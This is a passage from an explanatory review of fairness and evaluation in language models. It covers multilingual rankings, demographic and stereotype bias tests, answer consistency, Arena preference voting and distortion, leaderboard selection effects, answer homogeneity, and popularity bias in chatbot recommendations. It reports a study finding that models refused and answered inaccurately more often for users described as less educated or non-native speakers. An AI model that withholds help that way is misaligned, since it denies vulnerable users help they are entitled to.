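Further down the ranking, Qwen3.5-4B beats GPT-OSS-20B on average, but GPT-OSS-20B is ahead in the three lower tiers, by almost ten points in tier 1. GPT-OSS-20B is weaker than Qwen3.5-4B on understanding tests, which make up a larger share of the lower tiers, so the mix of tests doesn't explain its lead there. Aya-Expanse-32B and Sarvam-105B have nearly the same average, but Sarvam-105B is almost 12 points better in tier 2 and Aya-Expanse-32B is almost eight points better in tier 4. A company that can't run the largest model would need to compare models' results in the languages its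 customers speak. A tier's score is also an average, so the best model in a tier may not be the best in each of its languages.

The researchers also used a statistical model to separate the sources of variation in the scores. On understanding tests, models typically differed from the average model by about 15 points. A model's score in a given language was typically 4 points above or below what its general ability, the language's difficulty and the other measured factors would predict. Reversals on these tests should therefore occur mostly between models of similar ability. On reasoning tests, the two figures were about 6 and 5 points, so reversals should be more common.

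Features such as a language's script, family and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variation in understanding scores between languages and 92% of the variation in reasoning scores. The strongest single predictor was the similarity between a model's internal representations of that language and of English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity went with a score 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. This is a correlation, so making the representations more alike might not raise the scores.

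A model can also score evenly across languages while performing poorly in all of them. Sarvam-30B's understanding scores were slightly more even than Qwen3.5-4B's (a Gini index of 0.110 compared with 0.118), but its average score was lower in every tier.

### The same request from different people

Two people can also ask for the same thing in the same language and get different answers. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) took requests for a person's income bracket, based on census data, and had the language model Llama 2 rewrite them as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man were asking. Another model, OpenThinker2-7B, then answered them.

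| Supposed author of the request | Accuracy | Variability of answers |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 70% | 0.04 |
| White man | 70% | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 60% | 0.28 |
| Black man | 75% | 0.09 |

The four accuracies average about 69%, which doesn't show that accuracy was lower for requests in the supposed style of a Black woman. Answers to those requests also varied the most, as measured by entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer to a given request.

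This is weak evidence about real users. The rewritten requests show how Llama 2 imitates these groups, which may be very different from how their members write. The accuracies are reported without margins of error. If each came from 100 independent requests, the difference between 60% and 70% would have a standard error of almost seven percentage points, so chance could explain it. The test also can't show a rank reversal, because only one model answered the requests.

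Zhong and colleagues also took the most common answer to several versions of each request, which reduced the largest difference between two groups' distributions of answers from 0.16 to about 0.09. In a separate test with open-ended text, removing signs of the author's identity reduced the largest difference from 0.28 to 0.22. More similar answers are not necessarily more accurate, because a model can give everyone the same wrong answer.

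Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added a short description of the user to each question. Three leading models of the time gave inaccurate answers and refused to answer more often when the description suggested weak English, less education or a home outside the United States. The questions stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. But few real users introduce themselves this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often the difference occurs in ordinary use.

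### When the right answer contradicts a stereotype

Models can also make different mistakes depending on whom a question is about. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about two people who differed in race and either gender or social class. In one example, shop security staff are talking to a taxi driver with a Latino name and a dentist with an English name, and the model has to say which of them was not involved in theft.

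In half the questions, the text doesn't give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". Five of the six models chose it 82% to 91% of the time on questions about race and class, and at least 99% of the time on questions about race and gender. Llama 3 chose it only 46% of the time on race and class and 24% on race and gender, but its mistakes showed almost no overall lean towards stereotypes. All six models had bias scores between 0 and 0.05, where 1 means every answer is wrong and matches the stereotype.

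These low scores are a null result, but the test could not have shown much else for the five better models, because they named anyone so rarely that there were few answers to compare between groups. One fairness measure, which divides the rate of favourable answers for one group by the rate for another, often had no finite value because one group had no favourable answers.

In the other half, the text makes the answer clear. On questions about race and class, every model did worse when the right answer went against a stereotype.

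| Model | All questions | Answer fits a stereotype | Answer contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 80% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 79% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 79% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 | 69% | 76% | 58% |
| Llama 3 | 67% | 72% | 61% |

Boufaied and colleagues did not test whether these gaps were statistically significant, but there were 1,440 questions, and all six models had a gap of at least ten points. Overall scores hide this gap too. The three models with the best overall scores also did best when the answer contradicted a stereotype. The two rankings differ only in the order of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, whose overall scores are within each other's margins of error.

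On race and gender, the researchers report the opposite pattern for five of the six models, which did better when the answer contradicted a stereotype. That finding needs checking because, for all six models, the published accuracy on those questions matches the published bias score to two decimal places. The two numbers measure different things, so one set is probably a mistake.

### Hiring, lending and triage

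Small differences between groups are easy to confuse with random variation in a model's answers. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that they had made this mistake in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*.

Researchers gave language models invented profiles of job applicants, loan applicants and patients. Each profile came in six versions, identical except for a name that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model decided whether to advance the applicant, approve the loan or escalate the case, and gave a score.

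The earlier draft's comparison could suggest substantial bias even if the names had no effect. It found that the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same profile, but six random numbers usually cover a wider range than two. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs differ by 4.5 points on average and the highest and lowest of six differ by 10.1, so the ratio would be 2.25 without any effect from the names.

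Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves any given application with a probability of 10%, two runs produce different decisions 18% of the time. Six runs include both an approval and a rejection 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

Morla and colleagues corrected for chance in two ways. They compared the spread of six scores with the spread that six repeated runs would produce. They also shuffled the names among the six versions of each profile thousands of times and counted how often the groups' average scores differed by as much as they did in the real data. The second test should detect even a small preference for one group if it is consistent.

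They collected 7,909 decisions from Llama 3.1 8B and three of Anthropic's models. The two tests disagreed:

- **Wide spreads.** In two combinations of model, task and instructions, both with Llama, the spread was larger than noise would explain. But no group consistently scored higher or lower, and the estimates of noise were unstable.
- **Consistent differences.** In four combinations, all in hiring, there was a significant difference between groups, although the overall spread was no wider than noise. Names suggesting a white man got the lowest scores in all four.

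The differences in hiring were small, between 0.16 and 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs. If that standard deviation were 4 points on a 100-point scale, the differences would be 0.6 to 1.2 points. They were in the opposite direction from those that audits usually find.

Most of the results were null. No difference between groups in lending or triage remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Among the combinations with a stable noise estimate, 11 had a spread clearly below what noise would be expected to produce. The method detected a large bias that the researchers planted as a check, but it could still have missed small effects.

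The positive result also depends somewhat on the analysis. The researchers changed which comparisons to include in the correction after seeing that some of the data overlapped. Four differences remained significant under their final rule, six under the original one and three under a stricter method. Names also signal social class, so the effect may not be due to race or gender alone.

The benchmark's title refers to agents, but the models made each decision in a single response. Some instructions told the model to reason first, imagine a debate or request further details, but it never received more information. The results therefore don't show how bias might build up in an agent that searches, uses tools and acts on what it finds.

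### Right once or right every time

An average can also hide unreliability. Suppose one model has a 95% chance of getting any question right on each try. Another always gets the same 95% of questions right and the rest wrong. Both average 95% on a single try. If a question counts only when the model gets it right five times in a row, the first scores 77% and the second still scores 95%.

Boufaied and colleagues asked each of their models 448 questions, 20 times each, and found that more consistent models were not always more accurate. Gemma 3 was the most consistent, giving its most common answer 99.7% of the time on average, but it was right only 87.8% of the time. GPT-4o gave its most common answer 96.8% of the time on average and was right 95.5% of the time.

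A model can score high on a single try and still answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

An unpredictable mistake can affect anyone who asks, so unreliability is different from bias against a group. Unreliability can still affect some users more than others if the kinds of request they make fail more often.

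## Preference votes, and the range of answers that language models give

A benchmark with an answer key can't score a wedding toast or a holiday plan, because many answers would be good. For requests like these, developers show people two answers and ask which they prefer. They use the votes to rank models and to train them, and either way they turn many people's choices into a single score.

### Turning votes into scores

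The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and sees the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a strength and assumes that:

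chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A wins 75% of its votes against B, A is three times as strong as B. If B wins 60% against C, B is 1.5 times as strong as C. A is then 4.5 times as strong as C and should win 82% of votes against it (4.5/5.5), even if voters have never compared the two. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale on which a tenfold difference is 400 points, which puts A 191 points above B and 261 above C.

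This works only if a single quality ranking fits everybody reasonably well. When people want different things, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, and no set of strengths can reproduce that cycle.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, uses the same model. The developer uses people's votes to estimate a strength for each answer, called its reward. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high rewards, but penalizes it for moving too far from how it answered before.

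### When 60% want one style and 40% want another

Suppose 60% of users prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. One model always gives brief answers, and another gives them at random 60% of the time. When both answers are brief, each model wins half the votes, and when they differ, the brief answer wins 60%. The first model therefore wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 54% of votes and scores 28 Elo points higher, although it never gives 40% of users the style they want.

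| Model | Users who get their preferred style | Votes won against the always-brief model |
|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 60% | 50% |
| Brief 60% of the time, at random | 52% | 46% |
| Matches each user | 100% | 70% |

The votes correctly rank the always-brief model above the random one, which often gives people the wrong style. A model that serves both groups also does well in the votes, as the last row shows, but it must be able to tell the groups apart. A stranger's one-line request may not contain enough information for that.

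### How far votes can depart from what people value

Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose 60% of people value a brief answer at 0.6 and a detailed one at 0.5, while the other 40% value them at 0 and 1. The detailed answer has the higher average value, 0.70 compared with 0.36, but the brief one wins 60% of the votes if everyone votes for the answer they value more.

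People with weak preferences may vote less consistently, so the votes contain some information about how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that someone who values one answer d more than another picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). A higher β means people more reliably pick the answer they value more. If β is 5, the majority in this example choose the brief answer only 62% of the time and the minority almost never do, so the detailed answer wins with 62% of all votes. If β is above about 16, the majority vote consistently enough for the brief answer to win again.

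Even an unlimited number of votes may not reveal the best answer. Suppose a fifth of users value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β at 5, the first group choose X over any other answer 99% of the time and the rest choose it 38% of the time, so X gets about 50% of the votes overall. X therefore looks as good as the other answers, even though its average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

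Gölz and colleagues call the loss distortion, defined as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of what the method chose. They prove that if each user votes once and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). They also prove that the distortion of a Bradley–Terry ranking is at most the square of that number.

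| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF can do much worse than this because it penalizes changing the chatbot too much. This happens when people have mostly compared each of two candidate answers with a third that the chatbot rarely gives. The rewards then reflect how each candidate does against the third answer, which may be a poor guide to which of the two is better. In such cases, distortion can grow exponentially with β.

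An alternative called Nash learning looks for the mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion in the table, with or without the penalty. But it would not help the 40% who want detailed answers, because no mix beats always giving brief answers, so Nash learning would choose that too.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much value people lose on a real leaderboard. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena uses the same calculation, so its top model could be much less useful on average than another model on the list.

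### Learning a separate answer for each group

A chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method for choosing those answers. The developer lists groups in advance, such as students or people who have asked for short answers, and a user can belong to several. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group, combines the mixes for the groups a user belongs to, and updates those groups' mixes after the user's single vote. The paper proves that this gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole.

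One test used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one vote per person. The method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the value of its own best fixed choice instead of 78%. Rating coffees is very different from rating chatbot answers, and the other test used ratings generated by a language model.

Small groups are still at a disadvantage. The error in the guarantee depends on how many votes come from the group, so for the same error, a group with 1% of users needs 50 times as many total votes as a group with 50%. The method also can't help people whose needs don't match any group on the list.

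The public leaderboard Arena publishes its votes without demographic details, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) grouped them by the language of the request. It compared 23 models in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, and found pairs of models whose order differed between languages. A single score for each model hides these rank reversals.

### Who votes, and what wins their votes

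Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. LMArena described its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Anyone can take part, so the mix depends on who hears about the site and chooses to vote.

The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes this problem. The site's users are disproportionately people already interested in AI. They may also write short, simple requests to test the models, whereas an ordinary user would have a real task. A leaderboard can therefore accurately record its voters' preferences and still be a poor guide for, say, a pensioner who wants help with a tax form.

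Recruiting voters is one way around this. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports comparisons of 28 models by 23,404 paid participants in the UK and the US, sampled by age, ethnicity, location and political affiliation. Recruiting people this way costs far more than running an open website, but it lets researchers check whether groups disagree.

Voters can also respond to an answer's presentation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined formatting, length and language in about 137,000 votes from the French site, covering 116 models. Many of these features occurred together, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced the votes. LMArena adjusts for style by adding answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation, so that a model gets less credit for wins that its long or heavily formatted answers would predict. But if voters find a well-organised answer easier to use,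 the adjustment also removes some credit for real quality, as correcting a recommender for popularity can.

### Testing 27 versions before choosing one

Developers can enter unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the scores before deciding which version to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models. It found that Meta entered 27 private versions in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and that Google entered ten in the first three months of that year.

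Picking the highest of many scores overstates a version's strength, even when all the versions are equally good. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a version's score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best score among 27 identical versions would, on average, be about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who could keep the higher score and drop the other would have gained four places by luck.

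The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena complains that the researchers chose how much the simulated versions differed. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure looks reasonable for the part of the gain that is due to luck, which fresh votes after release remove.

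They don't remove the effect of choosing whatever voters like best. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. That is right if voters on the site want what other users want, but the Llama 4 release is a warning that the two groups can want different things. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version Meta had released to the public.

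Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the site. As the share of this data in the training set rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a language model as the judge. So the experiment shows that a developer can train specifically for this kind of request, but it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

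Developers had unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' suggestions. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of a privately tested model is preliminary until enough new votes come in, and Arena publicly lists every retired model. Developers must also confirm that a model listed ahead of its release is the one they will release. Arena reweights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. It still lets developers test several versions and see the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

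Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena makes its money by selling evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million a year.

No recommender study in the earlier sections showed developers choosing a system by its aggregate score in this way. Establishing a selection effect would also require evidence that some group of users got a worse model as a result, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not measure that.

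### How similar the answers are

If voters prefer one style and developers train models to win votes, the models might all drift towards the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as asking for a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, using settings that allow a lot of randomness.

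The researchers turned each answer into a vector and compared answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

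For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is far too low, since any two answers about the same thing will share words and a format. In Jiang and colleagues' data, they found pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one that described time as a river and another that described it as a thief.

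| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, as labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by a clustering program | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as reported in *Artificial Hivemind* | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a sampling method designed to increase variety. A similarity of 0.7 doesn't show that two answers express the same idea, but the models did repeat themselves more than the topic alone would explain.

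The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional chart, the answers formed two clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such pair of clusters when they analysed the full vectors. By their count, though, 90% of 2,150 answers from the original study's models mentioned a river, as did 81% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. They also tried 11 other topics and found that answers about time were among the least varied, so this example overstates how similar answers generally are.

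Nobody knows how varied people's answers to these requests would be. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and many people would probably make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Users can get more variety by asking for it. Asking the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The number of different ideas did not change significantly, and the researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

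### What preference training adds

A chatbot may repeat itself because its original training text did, or because preference training narrowed its answers. In the usual form of RLHF, the ideal result has a simple formula:

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(reward/λ)

The number λ sets the penalty for change, and a small λ means a weak penalty. In the example of brief and detailed answers, a 60–40 vote for the brief style makes its reward higher than the detailed style's by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

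| Brief answers before training | After training, λ = 1 | After training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

When the chatbot starts from an even split, a strong penalty makes it match the vote, while a weak penalty makes it almost always brief. In the second row, the chatbot was already brief 90% of the time, so most of the uniformity came from its earlier training. If users had no preference between the styles, preference training would leave that 90% unchanged.

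Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of many answers, and people often disagreed about which answer was better. The reward models that developers use to predict votes matched the average ratings less well when people rated answers about equally or disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training would favour that answer for no good reason, which could narrow the range of answers further.

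They did not test whether this causes the repetition. They cite earlier research linking a loss of variety to preference training, training on text from other models, and a lack of variety in the original data, but they do not determine which matters most here. Comparing a model's answers to the same requests before and after preference training would separate the effect of that training from the other causes. Similarity between companies' models is harder to trace because the companies keep their training data secret.

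### When everyone should get the same answer

Similar answers are a fault only when a request has several good answers. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol should get the same number, and two people who describe the same symptoms should get the same advice, whatever their names suggest about them. Jiang and colleagues sorted real requests and found 26,070 that had many good answers and 8,817 that did not.

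For open-ended requests, repetition often does no harm to the individual. Someone who needs one metaphor for a speech can use the river. Repetition becomes a problem when a thousand students hand in the same metaphor, or when one person asks for 20 ideas and gets the same idea in 20 forms. In the terms used in the recommender studies, the first case lacks aggregate diversity and the second lacks individual diversity. A vote on a single pair of answers doesn't measure either kind.

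### Asking a language model what to watch or buy

People also ask chatbots to recommend films, products and suppliers, which makes the chatbot a recommender system. It can pick up popularity bias in two ways, according to *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025). A model trained on a site's records can learn the popularity patterns in them, and a general-purpose model without that training still has associations with popularity from its original training text.

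Evidence on the strength of the bias is mixed. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) divided items into those above and below the average number of interactions, then compared the share of less popular items among the models' correct predictions with the share among their wrong ones. It concluded that popularity bias remains. As with other recommenders, some of the difference could arise because less popular items are harder to predict.

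*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025), however, cites work in which recommenders built on language models showed less popularity bias than traditional ones, and careful instructions reduced it further. This agrees with the earlier film experiment, which tested a simple recommender built on a language model.

Both findings can be true, partly because "popular" can mean two things. A conventional recommender learns which films have the most viewers on one site, while a general-purpose language model learns which films people write about. The language model may recommend a famous old film that few of the site's users have watched, and that film would count as unpopular in a test based on the site's records. The model would look less biased on that test even if it suggested the same famous films to everyone. Counting how many different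 films it recommends across all users would reveal the repetition.

The result also depends on what the language model is trained on. Li and colleagues' experiment on beauty products showed that starting with a language model is no protection if the developer then trains it towards a narrow target.

Chatbots usually give shorter lists than other recommenders. A streaming site can fill a row with ten films and include something for a minority taste, which Peng and colleagues showed can help even a user who will watch only one. A chatbot that names a single product can't do this, and its best guess for a stranger will often be a popular item. If thousands of buyers ask for one supplier and all get the same name, the advice may be sensible for each buyer, but smaller suppliers get none of these customers. The chatbot could instead ask what each buyer needs before answering, or name several suppliers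 and explain how they differ.
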